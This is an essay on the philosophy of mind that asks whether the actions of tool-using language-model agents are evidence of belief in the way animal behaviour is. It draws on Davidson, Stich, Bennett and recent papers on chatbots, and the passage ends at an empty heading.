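# Whether the actions of language-model agents are evidence of belief, as the actions of animals are

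## What belief is and what a language-model agent does

A belief is a state that represents how the world is and, together with what its holder wants, guides action. A woman who wants bread and believes that the bakery shuts at six leaves the house by half past five. Other people can learn what she believes from what she says about the bakery and from when she leaves. With human adults, both kinds of evidence are nearly always available, and it rarely matters which one an observer uses.

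Some creatures and machines provide only one sort of evidence of belief, either what they do or what they say. *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human* takes up the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that stands barking at the foot of a tree. People naturally remark that the dog thinks the cat is up there. The dog cannot confirm this, so an observer has only its behaviour to go on. A chatbot told the same story will write that the cat is up the tree, but it cannot go and look, or do anything else outside the conversation.

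At first, nearly all language models, the programs behind chatbots, only produced text, so the dispute over whether they believe anything was about their words. Many can now also run commands, search the web and edit files, and they continue based on the results. Their behaviour might therefore be evidence of belief, as a dog's is. But it might not be, because language models, unlike dogs, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which records what people did and why.

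### Belief and desire

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Philosophers use the word for everyday beliefs as well as creeds and considered opinions. For example, a person can believe that there is a coffee mug on the desk even while thinking of something else (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). People believe propositions, which are what sentences express. They can also have other attitudes toward the same proposition, as when one person believes that it will rain and another only hopes so.

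A desire is a state that ranks possible outcomes and, together with beliefs, produces action. Beliefs ought to match the world, but desires need not, and philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. For example, it is a mistake to believe that it is raining on a dry day, but not to want rain.

Beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. A person who believes that it will rain picks up an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry. Someone who likes getting wet can hold the same belief about the weather and leave the umbrella behind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives a similar example. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, an observer who knows both things can predict that he will stay away. If he wanted to see her, the observer could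 predict from the same belief that he would go.

Desire is also defined in terms of belief. On the most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), an organism desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. Without the reference to belief, the theory would imply that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Even with it, the theory faces a problem that Dennis Stampe pointed out. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may, through nerves, serve that way. His belief caused the double fault, although he did not want one. Evidently a belief can cause behaviour without guiding it, and the inference from action to belief requires that the belief guide the action.

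It is hard to infer a belief from a single action because the action also depends on what the person wants. A man who walks into the rain without an umbrella may have expected a dry day, or he may not mind getting wet. An experimenter can separate belief from desire by holding one fixed and varying the other. She can take someone who reliably hates getting wet, change the forecast he hears, and see whether his use of the umbrella changes. Or she can keep the forecast the same and change what he wants, say by offering him a large sum to arrive soaked. If he still uses the umbrella, habit looks like a better explanation than belief and desire. Much of the experimental work on animals uses versions of these two tests.

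Belief also comes in degrees, and the standard measure of degree is based on action. It is the most a person would pay for a bet that returns one dollar if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. If she thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her degree of belief that it is open is 3/4, and she should pay up to 75 cents. The price also depends on her desires, so it measures her degree of belief only if she wants money and 75 cents is worth three-quarters as much to her as a dollar.

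### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state with that content, playing a certain causal role. Jerry Fodor thought of such states as sentences in an internal "language of thought". On his view, a stored sentence counts as a belief only if it is ready for use in drawing inferences and working out means to ends. To explain where the content comes from, Fred Dretske proposed that an inner state represents a condition if it has the function of occurring only when that condition holds. Certain marine bacteria contain magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, steer them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. On Dretske's account, the magnets represent something, but the bacteria have no full-fledged beliefs, because beliefs require an integrated set of such systems,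 acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. For a representationalist, then, behaviour is only a sign of belief, and examining the inner states could overturn what the behaviour suggested.

Dispositionalists care much less about what happens inside the believer. They hold that a person believes there is beer in the fridge if she tends to act, speak and react in certain ways. Early versions of the view tried to define belief by outward behaviour alone. They had trouble with the umbrella problem and with people whose beliefs never show, such as a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges wrong. Later versions dropped the restriction to outward behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* treats a belief as the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, much as they associate a range of conduct with a personality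 trait. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so, go to the fridge when she wants one, infer that there is beer in the house, and feel surprise if the shelf is bare. Something can have only part of such a cluster. Malcolm's dog has many of the dispositions to act but none of the dispositions to speak, while a chatbot has the dispositions to speak and few others.

According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires whose attribution best predicts and makes sense of its behaviour. In Daniel Dennett's examples, an observer can predict a diver's path to the water from physics, and can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill from knowing what hearts are for. But to predict in practice that a woman named Heddy will board up her windows, make some phone calls and lay in food, the observer does best to attribute to her the belief that a hurricane may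 be coming and assume that she will act sensibly on it. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and he holds that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in patterns that the stance captures. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would have beliefs by this test. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, tied the test to the interpretation of language, which makes it much harder for an animal to pass. Both also accept that two incompatible sets of attributions can fit the same behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

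Of the three accounts, Dennett's is the easiest for a machine to satisfy. It is also the most open to challenge from rival descriptions, because it justifies attributing belief only when doing so predicts behavior better, or more simply, than a description that leaves belief out. For a language model, such a description would start from how engineers built it.

### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units whose connections have adjustable weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next:

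P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", for instance, a language model should assign a high probability to "be" as the next token. To generate text, the program picks a probable next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens in text and code from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words in total, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the pretrained model as a capable completion engine of little practical use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a list in a textbook would.

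To make the model usable, developers fine-tune it on selected pairs of prompts and good responses, which teach it the format of a conversation. They then adjust it using responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful and honest output. They further train the most advanced models to write out reasoning before answering.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and the training process strengthens whatever led to a reward. This works best where a program can check success. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Reinforcement learning is closer than pretraining to how a rat learns to press a lever for food, because it favours outputs that had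 a certain result rather than outputs that resemble what people wrote.

Finding out whether a language model has beliefs requires examining the trained system, because the objective that shaped it does not fully describe what it does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system trained to predict the next token does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot believe anything. The argument also leaves out the later stages of training. Rejecting it does not show that a model has beliefs.

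### The agent's loop

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it observes, chooses actions and receives their results. "Chooses" here means only that the model's output determines which action happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sums up the agent as the model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, processes its output, operates external tools and keeps the loop running without a person to guide each step.

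Suppose a user reports that the weekly sales report came out blank and asks an agent to find out why and fix it. The harness puts this request in the model's context window, the text that the model can process at one time, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model first generates reasoning text, such as "The data file may be missing. I should check the folder." It then generates a tool call, an output that makes software do something and return the result. Here, the call is a command to list the files in the folder. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the context window. The list shows that the file is there, under a new name.

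The model now runs again on the longer text. This time the reasoning is that the reporting script may still look for the old name, and the tool call opens the script, which does contain it. A third call corrects the name, and a fourth runs the report, which returns a page full of figures. The model then writes a message to the user with no tool call, so the loop stops.

In this ordinary arrangement the model's weights don't change from one step to the next, and only the text in the context window carries over. For longer jobs a harness usually supplies memory, for example by replacing the early part of the text with a summary or by letting the agent write notes to a file and read them later. An instance is one running copy of a model together with the text in its context window. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because they have received different results. If anything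 in the example believes that the file has a new name, the instance is a better candidate than the model, since another copy running elsewhere doesn't have that information.

The loop contains both speech and action, which are easy to confuse because the model produces both as text. The reasoning about the old file name is a stated belief, which is what a model says it takes to be true or probable, either in answer to a question or in its written reasoning. The edit to the script is action-based evidence, because it is what something would do if it believed the script contained the wrong name and wanted the report to work. We can't assume that the reasoning caused the edit. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logic of a model's written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is correct. A tool call also differs from a sentence in a chat because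 software executes it, and the result depends on what is in the folder.

### From judging text to watching behaviour

Early judgments of language models rested on what the models wrote, because they produced only text. GPT-3, which Millière and Buckner count as the first widely recognised large language model, appeared in 2020, and for some time afterwards a typical test consisted of a prompt and a reply. Sceptics attributed fluent replies to memorised text and shallow pattern matching. Others pointed out that the replies changed readily with the wording of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a stable belief behind them. Researchers could also look for traces of belief in a model's internal activations, but the models they studied were still mostly processing sentences. Millière and Buckner's survey still discusses belief almost entirely in terms of what models write and what researchers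 can decode from inside them, and it covers agents with tools two sections later, under agency.

Agents in 2026 can work through fairly long tasks without help. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of its research tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports these figures, which are the company's own and describe its own products. The article adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people have to correct.

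METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its latest tests of public models in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). According to a summary from the news site The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

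Both sets of figures measure tasks by human time. METR timed people completing each task, as Newsroom America explains, so "a week" is how long a person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner. The agent's speed hardly matters to the question of belief. A job of that size takes a long series of actions, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones, and an observer can go through the record and ask what the agent would have had to take to be true for each action to make sense.

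## How animals came to be credited with beliefs without language

Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) retells Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs straight for an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Saying that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak seems to help explain its behavior, because the cat's real position gives the dog no reason to be at the oak.

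People explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires, and in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) sets out the case for explaining dogs' actions the same way. Humans and the higher animals share ancestors and much of their behaviour, so it would be strange if beliefs and desires explained what humans do but not what dogs do.

Stich thought this was a good argument, but he also thought there was a good one on the other side. Davidson thought the other side was right.

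### Davidson's argument from language

Davidson held that nothing can have just one belief. A belief is about cats because of its connections with many others, such as that cats are animals, that they climb, and that they continue to exist when out of sight. In an earlier essay, which Stich quotes at length, Davidson discusses ancient people who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star. Davidson questioned whether we can be certain that people who believed none of this were thinking about the earth, because "too much mistake simply blurs the focus."

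The philosophers Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, read Davidson as holding that having too few beliefs also makes the content of a belief less definite. A dog has some expectations about cats and trees, but even people who think that dogs have beliefs don't credit them with the vast number that Davidson required. It is also hard to tell which belief the dog has. If it barks up an oak that is also the tallest tree in the garden, the barking doesn't show whether the dog thinks that the cat is in the oak or in the tallest tree.

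None of this yet makes language necessary, since an animal could conceivably have a rich web of beliefs and no words. For that, Davidson relied on an argument about the concept of belief, which Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs as follows:

- A creature that has any attitude to a proposition, such as a hope or a desire, has beliefs.
- A creature that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
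- A creature that has the concept of a belief has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs or desires. Davidson defended the least obvious claim in this argument, that believers need the concept of belief, by considering surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty changes his view of what is in it and also notices that his earlier belief was false. To notice this, he must understand that how things are can differ from how he takes them to be, which Davidson called having a concept of objective truth. Davidson thought this concept comes from communication. When two speakers respond to the same object and to each other, each can learn that the object is a certain way regardless of what either of them thinks.

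Roskies replies that the argument fails on each plausible meaning of "concept of belief". Psychologists often use the phrase to mean the ability to attribute false beliefs to others, which children acquire at about four on the standard tests. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they believe it. So having beliefs does not require the concept in this sense, and one of Davidson's premises is false. Some researchers, using tests without talking, report that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak. If the researchers are right, the concept doesn't require language, and another of his premises is false.

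Davidson probably meant something less demanding, an understanding that appearance and reality can differ. On this point, Roskies cites experiments in which the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. The infants, who had no language, were apparently surprised.

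Davidson can reply that the infant's longer look shows it expected two toys, but not that it was surprised in his sense, which requires noticing that one's own expectation was false. An infant might react to the mismatch without noticing that. But if a creature can expect two toys, react when it sees one, and then expect one, it is unclear why it must also think about its own expectations before they count as beliefs. Davidson's requirement seems to fit reflecting on beliefs better than having them. It is also unclear why learning about a shared world should require speech, since, as Roskies points out, two creatures can deal with the same object together without talking.

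Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, partly agrees with Davidson. She accepts that a creature acts for its own reasons only if its states are coherent and it can make mistakes, but she argues that animals can meet both conditions within a limited context. For example, a monkey might reason well about its social rivals but be unable to apply the same reasoning to food.

Even if language were the best evidence of belief, it wouldn't be the only evidence. Roskies compares language to the rash of Lyme disease, which is useful evidence of the disease even though some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes. The philosopher Diana Couto gives a milder reading of Davidson, in which he meant only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. That reading puts him much closer to Stich.

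### Stich's argument from content

In Stich's example, a dog named Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. We would naturally say that Fido believes a meaty bone is buried there. But Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the collarbone of a blue whale, and a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein might fool him. Nobody could explain the difference to him. We would not say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones, so Stich concludes that we should not say it of Fido. The same reasoning applies to meat, yards and burying, which leaves no English sentence that states what Fido believes.

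The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that animal psychologists might eventually work out the exact content of a dog's beliefs. Stich asks us to suppose they have a complete list of the shapes, textures and molecules that set off Fido's response to bones. It would be even less plausible to say that Fido believes an object with those properties is in front of him, since only someone who knows some geometry and chemistry could believe that. Stich's explanation is that we can state what someone believes only if their other beliefs are largely like our own. This limit comes from how we describe beliefs, so learning more about dogs would not remove it.

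Stich held that the ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether animals have beliefs, and he ended by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He thought that the concept combines two features. Beliefs interact with perception, desires and one another in a characteristic way, and they have a content that we can state. The beliefs of people around us have both features, but animals have states with only the first. If we require a content that we can state, then some ancient peoples had no beliefs, and neither will future scientists whose theories are different enough from ours, which is absurd. If we drop the requirement, we have to accept beliefs that are neither true nor false, because there is no sentence whose truth would make them true.

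Starzak and Newen reply that descriptions of belief are always approximate, even between people. In an example they borrow from Schwitzgebel, a boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says that he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Davy doesn't know his teacher's name, but his mother's remark still explains why he is crying. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so if describing a belief required a perfect match, nobody could describe anyone else's.

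Listeners also interpret a report of a belief in light of who holds it. When we hear that a three-year-old believes uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we understand why she is painting him a picture, and we don't suppose that she could define "uncle". We can understand a remark about Fido and his bone in the same way. We learn from it where he will dig and roughly what he expects to find, but we don't assume he knows any anatomy.

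This seems to answer Stich, but it assumes that Fido has a belief to describe. His pawing at the ground could instead be a habit or a reflex.

### Bennett's rule

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett worked out what it would take to tell whether an animal has beliefs. He started from the umbrella problem, which arises for animals too. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, points out that an animal that climbs a tree may have wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or wanted food and thought the treetop was edible, or wanted a mate and thought one was in the tree. An observer can invent a desire and a belief to explain any action. Bennett calls this the "libertine procedure" and considers it worthless, because nothing the animal does next could count against the explanation.

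He adds two constraints. The beliefs an observer attributes to an animal must depend in some regular way on what it can see, hear or smell. Its desires must stay fairly constant, or change for reasons the observer can detect, as when the animal has just eaten. An attribution made in one situation then has consequences for the next, and it can turn out to be wrong.

This implies Bennett's rule that an observer should attribute the belief that P only if the behaviour occurs across a class of situations that have something involving P in common, and nothing simpler. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and draws them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. These situations need have only the chemical in common, so there is no reason to attribute a belief about food to the animal.

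Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, considers a less obvious case, in which an animal gives a particular cry whenever there is a dark patch in the middle of a clear sky. The patch may trigger the cry, or the animal may think that a predator is near and want its group to be safe. If an experimenter keeps the patch but varies everything else, and the animal still cries, the trigger explanation gains support. But suppose the animal also cries at dozens of other kinds of stimulus that look, sound and smell quite different. Explaining the cries by a separate trigger for each kind becomes unwieldy, and we should look for one explanation that covers them all.

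We might find a single trigger, such as a faint smell that was present every time. Or we might find that the occasions have nothing in common except that each gives the animal evidence of a predator. In the second case, Bennett says, we may attribute to the animal the belief that a predator is near. The variety in what sets off the cry is enough, even though the cry is always the same.

The rule excludes explanations that are too easy, but Bennett was unsure what passing it shows about an animal. He imagined opening the animal's brain and finding thousands of mechanisms, each linking one kind of input to one kind of output, with no single item responsible for the whole pattern. He was sometimes strongly inclined to say that the animal would still believe that a predator was near. A dispositionalist could agree, but a representationalist could not, because nothing in the animal would represent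 the predator in a way that all its cries depended on.

### Decoupled representations

The philosopher Kim Sterelny's account describes a state inside the animal, called a decoupled representation. This is stored information that can serve many different actions and is tied to no single response. In his words, quoted by Starzak and Newen, beliefs "are relevant to many possible actions, but functionally specific to none". For example, the belief that it will rain can lead one person to take an umbrella and another to leave it behind.

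Ruth Millikan describes a simpler kind of state, the pushmi-pullyu representation. It registers a situation and directs a response to it at the same time, so there is no separate desire for it to combine with. Starzak and Newen's example is an ant that carries dead nestmates out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid triggers the removal, though the ant appears to know that they are dead. An observer who knows that the ant has registered the smell can predict fairly exactly what it will do, without considering what it wants. The ant varies its movements to suit the ground, but Starzak and Newen regard these variations as triggered responses too.

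The piping plover is harder to classify. When a predator on foot comes near its nest, the bird pretends to have a broken wing, which makes it look like an easy catch. It leads the predator away from the nest and then flies away. Plovers treat people as possible predators, but they can learn that a particular person who has come close before without attacking is harmless.

Starzak and Newen don't take this learning as a sign of belief, because it changes only which situations trigger the display. Once the plover has identified a predator near its nest, it can use that information only to perform the broken-wing display, so they count its representation of predators as pushmi-pullyu as well. Evidence of learning is therefore not enough to show belief, and an observer also has to find out whether the animal can do something new with what it has learned.

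Rats come closer to this. In a maze with eight arms, they can learn that if there is ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, there will be chocolate in arm 7 at midday. To use this, a rat has to combine the kind of food, the place and the time of day. Rats can also learn to ignore two of the arms and treat the other six as two separate systems of three. A fixed routine of turns would not easily allow this. Starzak and Newen therefore attribute to the rat the belief that, given what it found in arm 2, it will find chocolate in arm 7.

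Starzak and Newen's evidence from rats is better for flexibility in combining information than for flexibility in acting on it. The rats combine information in many ways, but they always respond in much the same way, by running down an arm of the maze. Starzak and Newen call the representation partially decoupled. The maze results also leave open whether the rat heads for arm 7 because it expects chocolate there and wants it, which is what a stricter test from the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson would check. Starzak and Newen's other examples involve a greater variety of actions. Chimpanzees have used water to float a peanut, and New Caledonian crows have dropped stones into water to raise its level and reach floating food.

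### Minimal belief

Starzak and Newen use these cases to define a minimal kind of belief with three parts. Animals and infants can have this kind of belief, and it gradually develops into the kind that adults put into words.

To be credited with beliefs, a creature without language must have states that carry information and are separate enough from its desires that it can combine them with various desires and with other information. These states must also have some structure. Alex, a grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, could classify one object as red, as round and as wooden, and could recognise the same colour or shape in other objects. An animal that can do this has states made of parts that it can combine in new ways. Finally, the creature must be able to register new information, group it with what it already has about the same thing, and adjust its states when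 the evidence changes.

On this account, an observer can have good reason to think that an animal has beliefs before she can say what they are. Stich's case against animal belief starts instead from the fact that nobody can say what Fido believes. Starzak and Newen think that the question of what an animal believes arises only once its behaviour as a whole shows that it uses information flexibly.

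### Why flexibility is a measure

Nearly all animals behave flexibly to some extent. It would be a major discovery if frogs had beliefs, and a definition that credited them with beliefs merely because their behaviour varies a little would make the word useless for explaining how animals differ. Starzak and Newen accept this objection to any account that treats flexibility as a threshold for having beliefs, and conclude that flexibility is a measure of how belief-like a state is.

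Their reason is that decoupling itself comes in degrees. Stored information may be useful for two actions, ten, or almost any. It can also be decoupled from a response in one way but not in another. For example, an animal may remember something for a long time before acting on it, so the memory is not an immediate trigger, but still be able to use it for only one type of behaviour.

A single animal can also use some information more flexibly than other information. Vervet monkeys have different escape responses for eagles, snakes and leopards, and their representation of each predator is closely tied to the matching response. But they can use what they know about social relations in their group for many purposes. A yes-or-no answer about whether vervets have beliefs would leave out this difference. Honeybees are at the lower end of the range. They learn how the sun moves across the sky where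 they live and keep track of the direction of a food source relative to it. Starzak and Newen are willing to attribute beliefs even to bees, but they think that bees use information less flexibly than rats or scrub-jays do.

Even people's beliefs are not completely decoupled from action, since each comes with typical tendencies to act. If belief required complete decoupling, humans might not have beliefs either. The philosopher Peter Carruthers prefers a sharp distinction, in which belief is fully separate from desire, and he attributes differences in animals' flexibility to differences in working memory. Starzak and Newen find it more plausible that evolution separated belief and desire gradually.

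The graded view sets no threshold for belief. Two people could agree about everything a bee does and still disagree about whether to call its states beliefs. They would have little left to argue about, though, because they would agree on how many uses the bee has for its information and how it responds to new evidence. A more serious difficulty is that flexible behaviour is only indirect evidence of belief. Starzak and Newen take beliefs to be real inner states, so Bennett's animal with thousands of separate mechanisms would behave flexibly without having beliefs. Actual animals are very unlikely to work this way, because it is hard to see how a rat could have acquired a ready-made response to every new arrangement of a maze that an experimenter might devise.

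### The features that count

These accounts suggest six features that make actions evidence of belief. Each comes in degrees, and any one alone is weak evidence.

- The action occurs in varied situations, and nothing simpler unites them than that each gives the creature evidence for the same proposition.
- What the creature does with the information depends on what it wants. If its desires change and the information stays the same, its action changes.
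- The same information guides several kinds of action, including new ones. It is easier to establish that an action is new for a laboratory rat, whose history the experimenter knows, than for a language model trained on trillions of words.
- The creature combines the information with other things it has learned, as a rat does with food, place and time of day.
- New evidence changes the information, and the actions that depend on it change as well.
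- When the creature is wrong about its surroundings, its action suits the situation as it takes it to be, as barking at the oak would make sense if the cat were there.

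## Whether speech without action can support belief

A chatbot without tools only replies to messages, so it has little opportunity to show the features that make an animal's actions evidence of belief. But its replies can be long, coherent and accurate, and people judge one another's beliefs largely by what they say. If conversation alone is good evidence of belief, then what a model does with tools only adds to that evidence. If not, the case for belief may depend on tool use.

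### The pot of water

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, imagines asking a chatbot whether a pot on the other side of the room is full of water. A person would walk over, look in and report back, which the chatbot can't do. Shanahan holds that the word "belief" is originally used in cases like the person's, where someone engages with the world, finds something out, and adjusts what she says and does.

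Shanahan compares a series of systems with this scene. The simplest is the bare model, which does nothing until a larger program runs it. He is willing to say that it encodes knowledge, but finds it misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. A chatbot is a little closer to the scene with the pot, because it has behaviour that people can describe. They naturally say things like "ChatGPT knows you're a computer scientist", and Shanahan accepts this as loose talk that helps them follow the conversation. He would not use "belief" in its full sense even for a chatbot that conversed as well as a person.

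Shanahan thinks the word "belief" needs less caution as engineers let a system take in images, then retrieve web pages and run code, and finally control a robot or a figure in a simulated world. Some readers had taken his earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models*, to mean that systems built on language models cannot have beliefs. He replies that the paper already described this progression, and that he was making a claim about when to use the word, not about the nature of belief.

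This makes his position fairly modest. People may have first used "belief" of creatures that move around and check things, but they wouldn't necessarily be wrong to extend it to something that can't. The example of the pot does show that the chatbot can't use the state of the pot to correct what it says about the pot. How much this matters depends on whether the chatbot has another way of finding out what state the pot is in.

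### Learning by being told

Shanahan claimed in an earlier paper that nothing has beliefs about the world we share unless it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply in *Going Whole Hog* that being told something is a way of encountering a new fact, so ChatGPT could learn such facts from its user. They argue that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

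In Cappelen and Dever's example, a user tells ChatGPT that he has a bag of 1,000 marbles, 999 large and red and one small and blue, and that he has picked one at random. ChatGPT puts its confidence that the marble is red at 99.9%. The user then says that the marble is small, and ChatGPT lowers the figure to 0%. When asked for the colour, it answers that the marble is very likely blue, which is slightly too cautious, since the only small marble is blue. Cappelen and Dever add that many people are dogmatic and respond badly to new evidence, yet nobody concludes that these people have no beliefs.

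The point about dogmatic people is true but doesn't help much, since even very dogmatic people notice ordinary facts, such as that a cup is empty. The marble example is more relevant, but the conversation would have gone the same way if the user had invented the bag of marbles, as he probably had. ChatGPT revised its answer correctly when the text changed, but it may have either treated the remark as information about real marbles or solved an exercise in conditional probability. The transcript is consistent with both.

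Cappelen and Dever also consider the objection that a chatbot has only testimony to go on and can't check it against anything else. They reply that more testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony, and that people's contact with the world is also indirect, since it passes through their sense organs. This seems right about what a believer needs. Most people have only heard or read that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, yet they believe it. But an observer trying to find out whether a chatbot has beliefs would like to change the contents of the pot without telling it, and see whether its answer changes. She can't run that test if the chatbot depends on her for all its news.

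### Representations inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask first whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and then whether the models have the dispositions to act that would make those states beliefs.

Philosophers have proposed various conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state should carry information about the thing and help cause the system's behaviour. Reasoning with it should follow familiar patterns, and its structure should match that of the thing it represents. Some theories add that it should come from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all of these conditions. They count training as a process of selection because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection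 keeps traits that help an animal survive.

One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained probes, separate programs that used the model's internal activations to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model doesn't seem to have succeeded by memorising games. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and when the researchers removed all the games that started with one of these moves from the training data, the model did equally well on the removed games.

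Goldstein and Levinstein also report results that count against a simple reading of such experiments. Other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT uses thousands of separate rules to choose its next move from the board position. It would then resemble the animal Bennett imagined, whose brain contained thousands of mechanisms and nothing that represented a predator. An important difference is that the probes did find something inside Othello-GPT that corresponds to the board.

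Having a belief about the board takes more than representing it. Goldstein and Levinstein use the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief as a disposition to act. Someone who believes that P is disposed to do things that would get her what she wants if P and the rest of her beliefs were true. Othello-GPT mostly outputs legal moves, but this is not the same as trying to win, and it is hard to say what it wants, if anything.

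Chatbots seem to have goals, but the goals shift, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that the one playing chess wants to beat the user and the one writing a poem has no interest in chess. Or the model might have a single stable desire, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe to satisfy that desire.

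The idea of separate agents fits how these systems work, since two instances of a model share no text. The desire to please looks too easy to attribute, because an observer can fit it to any reply unless something independent of the model's replies determines what would please the user. This is Bennett's objection to the "libertine procedure". Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of belief open. They expect it will be easier to answer for people who think beliefs are inner states, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model but have much less behaviour to study than they do with humans.

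### New names

Chatbots may do something with language that only a believer could do. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) begins with the opposite view, developed from a suggestion by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that a language model is a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because whoever wrote the page used it to refer to him, and the photocopier needs no beliefs.

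Language models also write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald think this view can explain them. The words get their meanings from the training text. The model is sensitive to what makes sentences in that text intelligible, so its new combinations of words make sense too.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name couldn't have got its reference from the training text. They also describe a task, which they expect models to manage, where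 a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes it using the names. Nobody could have referred to those parts earlier, because they didn't exist.

Someone who thinks that models only pass on human meaning has to find a human who gave these names theirs. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people whose feedback shaped the model's responses. But models without that training can probably do the task too.
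- The developers. But two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything.
- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and the model's answer would seem just as meaningful.
- The reader. They find this the most promising candidate, but a reader can make equally good sense of a sentence that the wind happens to draw in sand, and that sentence means nothing.

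The simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, which would also predict how it answers further questions about Starlight. An interpretationist would count this as evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. So Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be right should become more confident that language models have such states.

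They say clearly that they mostly assume success at these tasks rather than measure it. The Starlight example is also more ambiguous than it might seem. The paranoia suggests Robespierre, but Starlight could also be Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. An experimenter could restart the conversation many times from the end of the description, and ask each time where Starlight was born and what he did for a living. If the answers always fit Robespierre, the supposed intention would help predict them. If they sometimes fit Saint-Just, the name would seem to have referred to no one in particular until somebody asked.

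### Attempts to explain belief away

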